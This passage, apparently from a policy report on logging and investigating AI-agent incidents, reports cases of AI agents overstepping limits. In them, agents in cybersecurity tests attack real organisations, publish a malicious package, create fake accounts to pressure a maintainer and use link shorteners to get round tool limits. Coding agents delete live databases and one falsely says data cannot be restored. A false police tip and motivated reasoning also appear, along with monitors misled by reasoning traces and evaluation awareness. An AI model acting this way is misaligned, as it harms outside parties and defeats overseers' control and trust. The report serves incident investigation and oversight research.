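| Integrity | Uncertain: some false entries, and a board that agents might have altered | Equally uncertain, unless the log was beyond the agents' reach |
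| Retention | Good for 7 to 13 July, poor before that | Probably better, since small logs are cheap to keep |
| Access | Broad, but voluntary and on OpenAI's terms | Easier to grant, since the log would reveal fewer secrets |
| Readability | Poor without AI readers, which made mistakes | Easy to search, but often impossible to interpret |

An event log would have had advantages. OpenAI's alerts in June and July came from ordinary security signals (a network scan, trouble on the package server and unusual account activity), and nobody had to read an agent's reasoning to notice them. With an event log, investigators also would not have had to reconstruct when actions happened. The simplest improvement to OpenAI's records would be to add a timestamp to every action in the transcripts.

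An investigator with only an event log would have seen roughly 1,200 agents creating folders on a package server, and hundreds of them later connecting to Hugging Face. The investigator could reasonably have suspected that an outsider had hijacked the test, or that the agents were trying to get the answers. The log would not have contained the assignments agents gave each other, their remarks about what the user had authorised, or their mistaken belief about the scorer.

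## Other agent incidents and what their records showed

Hugging Face noticed the July attack on its systems, and its findings helped OpenAI trace the attack to OpenAI's own agents within days. Anthropic had no such help in discovering that its models had also broken into real organisations during tests, in some cases months earlier. It found the break-ins by searching its old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed its incident, and the first victims it contacted had not noticed them.

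### The search of 141,006 test runs

The first search began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That day, staff found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and they stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents. On 27 July they notified the three organisations affected and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments.

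In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped once it concluded the company was real.

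The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of test transcripts. Sampling is a poor way to find something so rare. A company that reviewed a random 1% of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

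A simple event log could have revealed the mistake sooner. These tests were supposed to have no internet connection, so a single outside address in a network log would have justified an alarm, even if nobody read Claude's reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have reviewed their transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. They could not have learned from the network log why Claude attacked, but they could have used it to stop the later runs.

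Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests and found other badly configured environments that models had made use of, though none of these cases led to a break-in elsewhere.

### The batch that the first search missed

Anthropic's first search missed one set of transcripts because it covered only the runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and Anthropic was wrong about that set. It discovered the omission in August, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system. Outside scrutiny also exposed a gap at OpenAI, where outside investigators showed that their first set of transcripts was far from complete.

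Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

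That result is reassuring, but the four known cases were a weak test of the method because Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. The first scan might also have missed a run that reached the internet without leaving an obvious sign in its transcript.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that companies have a legal duty to report an incident only once they know about it, and argues that few other developers could have run such a search. The limit on reporting duties is important because a company that never looks may never have anything to report. But the article overstates how hard the search is. The first search found three of the four incidents in two days. The much larger search was needed to gain confidence that there was nothing else to find, and a smaller company would have far fewer transcripts to check.

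The transcript of the January incident changed how serious it looked. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model had accidentally disabled its intended target, which made the exercise impossible. It repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test environment kept it from leaving. It then attacked a real system and continued until its computing budget ran out. An investigator with only a list of the attacks might have concluded that the model was unusually determined to succeed.

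The reasoning traces also let Anthropic measure how the model described its situation. About 87% of its reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, and only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else. These figures describe what the model wrote, and Anthropic had recently learned to be careful about treating such writing as evidence of what a model believes.

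### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that Claude had falsely believed this when it attacked real systems.

Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. It now attributed the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

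The transcripts already contained some of the evidence for the second explanation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When it later met further signs that the internet was real, it noted several times that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real. A model that was sure it was in a simulation would have had little reason to add this. Anthropic found further evidence by replaying the run and examining the model's internal activity, though it calls the evidence from internal activity weak.

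Opus 4.7's transcripts led to a different explanation. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. The prompt was also an important record, because it did not state which systems Claude was allowed to attack. An investigator with the model's reasoning but not the prompt could easily have blamed only the model.

Automated readers can make the same mistake Anthropic made in July. Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run. It found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated, but that they caught the other incidents. The AI readers in the OpenAI inquiry similarly tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. A monitor that first read only the tool calls and their results might be less easily misled.

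Outsiders can check part of this account because Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript with light redactions. In July, Anthropic said it could not release more because it had to protect the affected organisations.

### METR's inquiry into Anthropic

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The terms are in some ways broader than those OpenAI gave its outside investigators. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. Anthropic had said in July that it was discussing letting METR run the relevant models, which OpenAI's outside investigators could not do.

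As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings, so the public explanation of the incidents still comes almost entirely from Anthropic.

Two other METR publications show how much an outside review's value depends on its terms. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its models' risks using only the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The reviewers expected later work to have different terms.

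In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much greater access. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions and to tell readers whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of it.

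### The false tip to Philadelphia police

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes four kinds of less serious behaviour that Anthropic also found in its review of old transcripts. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic called the effects minimal.

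The case that attracted the most attention happened on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the form and claimed to remember seeing "someone matching the description" nearby.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic could show Claude had made this up by comparing the tip with the web page, which contained no description of the killer. Claude's instructions also mattered, because they told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. An event log might have recorded only that an agent had submitted a form on a site, which could have been a harmless search.

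The police had a second record, but they knew nothing of the incident until Anthropic told them on 7 October, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. They then found the tip in their website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. This independently supports Anthropic's account of what happened and how little effect it had. But the police could hardly have discovered the problem themselves, because a false tip from Claude looks much like one from a person.

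Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates Anthropic's discovery of the tip to 28 September. If that is right, the company took 72 days to find it and another nine to tell the police. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of that time passed before anybody at Anthropic read the transcript, so a shorter reporting deadline would have removed only a small part of the delay.

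The operator of da.gd, a link-shortening service, noticed Claude's activity without being told and contacted Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Website owners can sometimes detect an agent from the pattern of its requests, but they usually won't know what task it was doing.

As Rijo notes, Anthropic's report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. Without these figures, safety researchers cannot estimate how often Claude works around a restriction, although Anthropic probably has the records to do so. Anthropic was still reviewing a much larger set of lower-risk transcripts in October and said it would report new cases.

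### The UK institute's test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity test when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Unlike in Anthropic's four incidents, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the connection would not have been a warning sign, and an investigator would have needed to see what the model did online.

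The institute published its first report on 4 August, less than five weeks after the earliest possible date of the incident. The institute ran the test but did not develop the model, so it has less reason than the developer to protect the model's reputation. That makes its report better evidence than a developer's own account would be. The institute still has some reason to protect its own reputation, because it designed the test and left the model's usual cyber safeguards off.

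### How long the records had to last

The last two columns compare the delay in each case with two retention periods. Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems is six months. Each column shows whether a transcript would still have existed at discovery if the company had deleted it as soon as that period ended.

| Incident | Date | Discovery | Delay | After 30 days | After six months |
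|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 breaks into a system | January 2026 | August 2026 | Six to eight months | Deleted | Deleted |
| Earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About three to four months | Deleted | Available |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days | Deleted | Available |
| UK institute's test | July 2026 | By 4 August 2026 | Under five weeks | Probably available | Available |

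The Act's logging duty did not cover any of these tests, because it has not yet taken effect and testing a model's hacking skills is not one of the high-risk uses. Anthropic had kept the transcripts for its own reasons. But the January incident shows that six months can be too short even when a company has a full transcript, the staff to read it and a strong reason to look. A company with a less obvious problem could easily take longer to find it.

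Privacy is a fairly weak objection to keeping the transcripts of tests like these longer, because they mostly record a model working on invented tasks, although they may include data taken from real victims. The objection is much stronger for customers' records.

### Coding agents that deleted databases

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute study models professionally, so they had full transcripts and people who knew how to interpret them. Their cases are the best documented, but an ordinary deployer may not be able to reconstruct an incident as fully. Two cases in which coding agents deleted customers' databases are more typical.

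In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

Lemkin could see his conversation with the agent and published parts of it. Replit ran the agent, hosted the database and controlled the backups, so it was best placed to reconstruct the event. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and promised to separate test databases from live ones. Because the admission embarrassed Replit, it is good evidence that the deletion happened. But it does not explain why the agent ignored its instructions, and outsiders could not check that without Replit's records.

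The records were more scattered in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that he had been using the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials while working on a test version of the software. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The command also deleted the backups available to Crane, because Railway stored them in the same place as the data. Railway later recovered the data from its own backups.

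| Record | Replit case | PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's conversation and actions | Replit; Lemkin could see the conversation | Crane, through Cursor |
| The deletion, as the database host received it | Replit | Railway |
| Backups | Replit | Railway |

An investigator of the PocketOS case would need records from both Cursor and Railway. The conversation in Cursor could show why the agent tried to delete something and where it found the token. Only Railway's records could show what the token allowed and exactly what the command removed. The command would have looked like a valid customer request to Railway's systems, so Railway's log alone would not have shown that an agent had made a mistake.

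Both customers noticed the loss quickly, without the long delays of the laboratory cases, which is partly why the public knows about these incidents. If an agent had changed a few prices or deleted one old customer record, the owner might not have noticed until the conversation and the backups were gone.

Both also published explanations the agents gave afterwards. The PocketOS agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. It wrote this in reply to an angry customer who had already told it what had gone wrong, though many readers treated it as a confession. The Replit agent's statement that the data could not be restored was false, as Lemkin found from the backups. An investigator should give more weight to what an agent wrote before the deletion, and to the host's record of the command, than to any explanation the agent gave later.

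## Experiments on finding causes from agent records

An investigator of the PocketOS deletion would have to combine records from several companies. Researchers have tested an easier case, in which the investigator has a complete transcript of a failed run and only has to find the mistake. AI models still misidentified the step where the mistake occurred more than half the time, and human experts were sometimes unsure.

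### Defining the decisive step

Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a "decisive error" as a mistaken action in a failed run that, if replaced with a correct one, would make the run succeed, assuming the earlier steps stay the same and the later steps go right. When several errors qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

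*DeFA* (2026), which proposes a method for this task, includes a small example. One agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 outputs a wrong count. Step 19 only passes on the result of the comparison, and both the method and the human label place the decisive error at step 16.

The gap was far longer when Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious software package. Anthropic found that the model committed to the plan at around action 67 and published the package at around action 1,400. It spent most of the time in between trying to get the email account and phone number it needed to register. Someone working backwards from the harm would have to read more than 1,300 actions to reach the decision that explains them.

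The formal definition is awkward to apply to this case because it assumes that everything after the repaired step goes right. A model that rejected the plan at action 67 might still have adopted it at action 80. Under a literal reading, a harmless early slip could also count as "decisive", because the assumed corrections to later steps would rescue the run anyway. In practice, people have to judge which mistakes were serious enough to matter.

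### How often AI models find the mistake

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When, with 184 labelled failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The systems' task was to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. Most were teams assembled by an algorithm, and their runs lasted at most ten steps. One was a more mature system designed by engineers, with runs of 5 to 130 steps.

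Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, roughly 27 minutes each. They had to follow each agent's logic and sometimes visit the websites it had used to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was uncertain about 15% to 30% of the labels before the group discussed them. The experts agreed on the final labels, but nobody confirmed them by repairing the blamed step and running the system again.

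The researchers then gave the logs to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading one step at a time until a mistake appeared worked best for naming the step, but averaged only 14.2%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at naming the step fell to nearly zero.

*FALAT* (June 2026), a method that uses the dependencies between steps to guide its search, did considerably better. The table compares its best results with GPT-4o's best results using any of the three original methods.

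| Task | Random guess | GPT-4o, 2025 | New method, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the agent, short runs | 29.1% | 54.3% | 68.0% |
| Name the step, short runs | 19.1% | 25.5% | 46.0% |
| Name the agent, hand-designed system | 12.0% | 55.2% | 73.0% |
| Name the step, hand-designed system | 4.2% | 8.8% | 29.1% |

Accuracy at naming the step more than tripled on the realistic system in about a year, but the method was still wrong seven times out of ten. Some of the gain seems to come from a newer model, since Claude Sonnet 4 reached 18.9% on that task without any special method. All these results predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

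A wrong answer can still be useful if it is close to the right step. In the 2025 experiments, when GPT-4o read the whole log at once, its answer was within five steps of the labelled one in 43% of the hand-designed system's failures. That could tell an investigator where to start reading, though it would be a poor basis for assigning blame. The methods were also more reliable across many failures than on single ones. All three correctly identified which agent in the hand-designed system made decisive errors most often, a result that a safety researcher or developer could act on.

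Other failures involve many mistakes at once. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 records of agents searching for information or fixing software. Specialists in software and log debugging found 841 errors in them, nearly six per record. Some were reasoning errors, such as invented tool results, while others came from outside the model, such as a service that refused further requests. AI models then had to find and classify each error. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on getting both the location and the type right.

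This benchmark does not test whether a system can identify which error caused the failure, so even a perfect score would leave an investigator with a list of possible causes. The labels may also be disputable. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes step-by-step labels as costly and often ambiguous, because finding the decisive step can require expert knowledge of the task.

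### What a missing piece costs

A logging mandate has to specify which records to keep, so the most useful experiments would remove one item at a time from the records and measure how much worse investigators do. Two experiments come close to this.

Zhang and colleagues tested their methods with and without the correct answer to the question the agents were working on. With the answer, the methods named the agent more accurately in every comparison, but they named the step more accurately in only three of six. The largest gain in naming the step came on the short runs, where reading step by step found the right step in 25.5% of cases with the answer and 15.3% without it. An agent's log would not normally contain the correct answer, since the agent did not know it. A deployer may have to supply similar information, such as the invoice that an agent should have paid.

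Anthropic tested how removing the reasoning from transcripts affected an automated monitor. With the reasoning included, the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its incident. With only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning improved detection because it also removed the model's claims that the internet was simulated.

The internal research model's transcript gave the opposite result. The monitor flagged that incident, but probably only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. The tool calls and results alone would not have been enough for the monitor to flag it.

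These tests measured whether a monitor noticed harm, which is easier than finding its cause. They still support reading an agent's actions both with and without its reasoning, and records that store the two separately make this easier.

### Reasoning traces as evidence

Mythos 5's trace suggests that the model attacked because it mistook the real internet for a simulation. To test this, Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but something about the run changed how it interpreted it.

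Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers shortly after it committed to the plan, but in almost none by the time it published the package. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question promised that its answer was a private note (27% compared with 13%). An investigator who questions a model should vary the wording and ask at different points in the run, because a single answer could be badly misleading.

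The UK AI Security Institute used a different check on its own incident, in which Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked the model whether the project's maintainer was a real person and compared its arguments with the facts. In about 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file that suggested the maintainer used an AI coding tool, as many human programmers do. In 12%, it treated the correct date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation.

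The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. Honest confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction. The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 had engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue its task. An investigator can check for one-sided errors without trusting the trace, but needs the tool results the model was reasoning about.

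What a trace leaves out is harder to interpret. When the institute replayed the scenario with several models, they mentioned real-world harm in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. In the remaining runs, the models may never have considered the harm, or may have considered it without writing it down. OpenAI and the UK institute reported in late 2026 that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so this problem is likely to grow.

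Tools that examine a model's internal activity might eventually help. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, one such tool produced a description suggesting the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can invent things.

### What a replay requires

In a replay, an investigator restarts a model from a recorded point in a run, usually after changing something, to see whether it acts differently. This requires the exact model version and its settings, the complete input at that point, and the state of the tools.

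A model's complete input can differ from the full history of the run because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. In long runs, the scaffold periodically replaces older material with a summary, a step called "compaction". If the log contains the original messages but not the summary, nobody can reconstruct what the model was working from. In the UK incident, the summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people, which may have helped the mistake persist. In Anthropic's incident, the share of answers in which Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm rose from near zero to about 40% after one compaction.

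The state of the tools is harder to restore. A website may have changed since the incident, and investigators cannot let a model attack a real company again. Both Anthropic and the UK institute had another AI model write plausible tool results instead. If the log contains the original results, that model can imitate them.

Even with all this in place, identical inputs can produce different outputs. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different word can lead to a different tool call, whose result then changes the rest of the run. Fixing the random seed or setting the temperature to zero removes much of this variation but may not remove all of it, because servers process requests in groups and the grouping can slightly change how the calculations round off. Repeated replays therefore show how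 often an outcome occurs rather than giving a yes or no answer.

That rate can contradict the impression a log gives. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised a real company, which suggests that it leaves real targets alone. But when Anthropic restarted it from that moment many times, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so the good outcome in the log may have been mostly luck.

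### Changing one fact at a time

A log may fit several explanations equally well. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company after noting that the company was real. It might have cared too little about whether its target was real, or it might have believed that the exercise gave it permission. Anthropic tested these explanations by changing one part of the transcript at a time, and did the same with the other two models.

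| Model and situation | Change | Result without the change | Result with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, facing the real company's site | A public record showing that the business was years old | Acted against the site in 69% of replays | 67% |
| Opus 4.7, same situation | A banner forbidding access | 69% | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7, same situation | A firm note in the user's turn forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
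| Mythos 5, about to adopt its plan | Tool output with signs of a real service | Acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays | About 45% |
| Research model, on recognising a real company | An invented name in place of the real one | Stopped in 5.5% of replays | 0% |
| Research model, same situation | A statement in its reasoning that the situation was real | 5.5% | 100% |

For Opus 4.7, further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, while a sign that the model lacked permission sharply reduced the attacks. This supports the second explanation. It also suggests a simple fix, which is to state in the prompt which systems the model may attack, since the original prompt had not done so.

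The result for Mythos 5 casts doubt on its trace as an account of why it acted. When there were signs of a real service, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead just as often. If it had acted only because it thought the internet was simulated, these doubts should have made it more cautious. It gave up its original route only when the tool output included a line explicitly identifying the host as on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

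Replays can also test the effect of something missing from the original run. The research model had no easy way to give up after its intended target went offline. When Anthropic told it that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it did so in every replay from that point. The lack of this option therefore probably contributed to the attack. An investigator might suspect this from the transcript but could not confirm it, because the model never had the option in the original run.

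These experiments need controls because any inserted text can affect a model. Adding a neutral sentence to the research model's reasoning raised its stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%. An investigator who compared a pointed sentence only with the unedited transcript would have overestimated the effect of the sentence's meaning.

### The UK institute's replays

Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code. They replaced the misleading words in its summary, then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

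Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. But when the researchers asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to usually answer that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. An investigator who had only questioned the model would have badly misjudged how it would act.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays. As with Opus 4.7, a prohibition worked much better than facts about the target. This experiment isolates the prohibition's effect less well than Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.7, because the summary already contained the 16 clarifications. The researchers also added the clarifications in randomly chosen groups, so the results do not show which one mattered most.

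Where a replay starts strongly affects its result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of the institute's original test. The replays began when the model was already about to attack, so their much higher rate is not surprising. The replays are good evidence about what would have stopped the attack at that moment, but weaker evidence about why the model chose to attack in the first place.

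Anthropic measured this momentum by replaying its own incidents. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. An investigator who finds such a reminder in a transcript should therefore check how much the agent did between it and the harmful act.

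### Causes that lie in training

Some causes lie outside the run, and testing them requires a different model. For Mythos 5's training, Anthropic removed some tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It later took a copy from midway through training and gave it more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where a lower score means less biased reasoning, the new version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic now calls the removal a mistake, although it has not found a single root cause for the model's behaviour.

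Anthropic also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight released models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in ways that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. OpenAI reported that its own training had sometimes rewarded cheating, so it is plausible that this training contributed to the July attack. The experiment cannot confirm this because it used a different company's model in a simplified scenario.

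### Benchmark failures and simulated incidents

The failure attribution benchmarks are easier than real investigations. Their questions have known answers, so it is already clear that a run failed. The logs are complete, and no attacker has tried to hide anything. Some of the mistakes are partly artificial. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to produce more errors.

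Who&When also requires each answer to name one agent and one step, but real incidents often have causes that do not fit this form. Anthropic's models could attack outside systems only because a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open. That mistake happened before the first step of any transcript, so even a perfect answer by the benchmark's standard would omit it.

Replays start from real incidents, but the model may detect that it is in a simulation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, it wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

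This awareness can distort the results in either direction. A model that thinks its targets are fake may attack more freely, while one that suspects a test of its conduct may behave better than usual. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of this kind in only 2% of runs, but newer Claude models suspected this much more often, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

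In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In all of those runs, it had concluded that the whole environment or the people in it were fake. That conclusion was correct in the simulation, so the rate does not establish how often the model would wrongly reach it on the real internet.

Comparisons between replays are more reliable than any single rate, because a flaw in the simulation or in the AI model that grades the results is likely to affect both of the rates being compared. When Opus 4.7 saw a banner forbidding access, the rate fell from 69% to 23%. This is good evidence that permission mattered, even if neither number would hold outside the experiment.

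## How good mandated and default logs are when measured

The experiments on failed runs used complete transcripts that researchers collected for the purpose. An investigator has to work with whatever a system recorded in normal use, where entries may be missing, wrong or impossible to decode. Regulators and accident investigators have measured these faults in trade reports, flight recorders and the security logs of US federal agencies. For AI agents, there are only scattered checks of what common products record.

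### Error rates in the Consolidated Audit Trail

In June 2026, the US audit trail for share and option orders had error rates of 0.1789% for shares and 0.2010% for options, according to CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026). That is about one error for every 560 share records.

A share order that passes through several brokers can produce many records, however. If an order generated 20 records and errors fell on records at random, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − (1 − 0.001789)²⁰, or about 3.5%. Real errors probably cluster, because one faulty program repeats the same mistake, so the chance would be lower for most orders and much higher for a few firms' orders.

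The published monthly rate is also narrower than the error rate defined in Rule 613, which is the share of reported events whose data do not fully and accurately reflect what happened in the market. The published rate is the number of compliance errors counted against firms, divided by the number of records processed. Automatic checks can find a missing field, an impossible code, or an order that one broker reports sending and no other broker reports receiving. They are unlikely to catch a plausible customer number that belongs to the wrong customer. The error rate as Rule 613 defines it is therefore probably higher than the published one.

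The comparison between brokers is the most demanding of these checks, because one firm's report has to agree with another's. On 26 October 2020, the day it began for shares, A-Team Insight's *The Next CAT Deadline is Here* described the error rate as high and said firms were still struggling with parts of the task. The article is weak evidence of how bad the reports were, because its data came from Gresham Technologies, which sells software for this kind of work. The exchanges' 2016 plan allowed an initial error rate of up to 5%, which at least suggests that its designers expected far more errors at the start than firms make now.

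CAT NMS Plan gives each firm a daily error rate and a monthly report card that compares it with similar firms. Since firms have only a few days to make corrections, staff learn of a fault while they can still find its cause. Part of the audit trail's large budget pays for this checking, and a company that keeps logs on its own servers gets no comparable feedback.

### Faulty transaction reports in Britain and the EU

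A regulator can receive faulty reports every day for years without noticing. In March 2019 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the Swiss bank UBS £27.6 million for 135.8 million errors in its transaction reports between 2007 and 2017. About 86.7 million of the errors concerned trades that UBS failed to report completely and accurately, and the other 49.1 million were reports of trades that it did not have to report.

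The unnecessary reports suggest carelessness more than concealment, since a bank gains nothing by sending them. The regulator blamed how UBS managed system changes, maintained its reference data and tested whether its reports were complete and accurate. A correctly formatted report can still give the wrong time or buyer.

EU rules that took effect in 2018, and that Britain kept after leaving the EU, require firms to compare their own trading records with samples of the data the regulator received. This can reveal errors that a format check would miss, because staff can see where a report differs from the original trade.

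ESMA (2026), the EU's markets authority, reports that quality has since improved measurably across its main datasets, and describes better data and wider use as a "virtuous cycle". This is plausible, because a supervisor who relies on a field will notice when its values make no sense and ask the firm to correct them. A&O Shearman's *ESMA 2025 report on the quality and use of data* gives the example of ESMA now using transaction reports to calculate transparency indicators, the statistics used to help decide how much trading information the market has to publish. Data on securities lending and similar deals still need work.

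ESMA is assessing its own programme, and quality and use may both have risen for another reason. For instance, the rules for reporting derivatives were stable during 2025, and firms make fewer mistakes when a format stops changing.

### Flight recorders that investigators could not decode

Even if a flight recorder survives a crash intact, investigators can make little use of it without the documents needed to convert its numbers. One layout stores airspeed as a whole number from 0 to 4095, which is multiplied by 0.25006 to get knots, so 560 means 140 knots. Investigators who don't have the equation can't work out the speed from the stored number, and a sign error in the conversion for roll makes a roll to the left look like a roll to the right.

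Airlines have often lacked these equations. In 1991 the NTSB described this problem in its investigation of USAir Flight 5050, which ran off a runway at LaGuardia Airport in 1989, killing two passengers. The airline could read its own recorders with the manufacturer's automated process, so it did not have the underlying documents to hand, and the manufacturer could at first supply only a partial list. The problem was still common in 1997, when the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) reported that poor documentation had prevented accurate and complete readouts in recent investigations.

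The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, found the same thing eight years later. Its *Flight Data Recorder Read-Out* (May 2005) describes more than a dozen cases. In one, the only person at the airline with access to the documents was on holiday. Ten days later that person sent a document the agency already had, which lacked the conversion equations. The contractor that analysed the airline's flights had never received the right documents either. It used a standard layout for similar aircraft and said the results were "good-enough" for most parameters.

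In other cases, the recording itself was faulty. After one event in 2001, investigators could not reach a conclusion because the recorder had not stored the angle of bank correctly. After another in 2000, the recording contained zeros and ones but no flight data. The failure had lasted at least 25 flight hours, although a cockpit light should have warned the crew.

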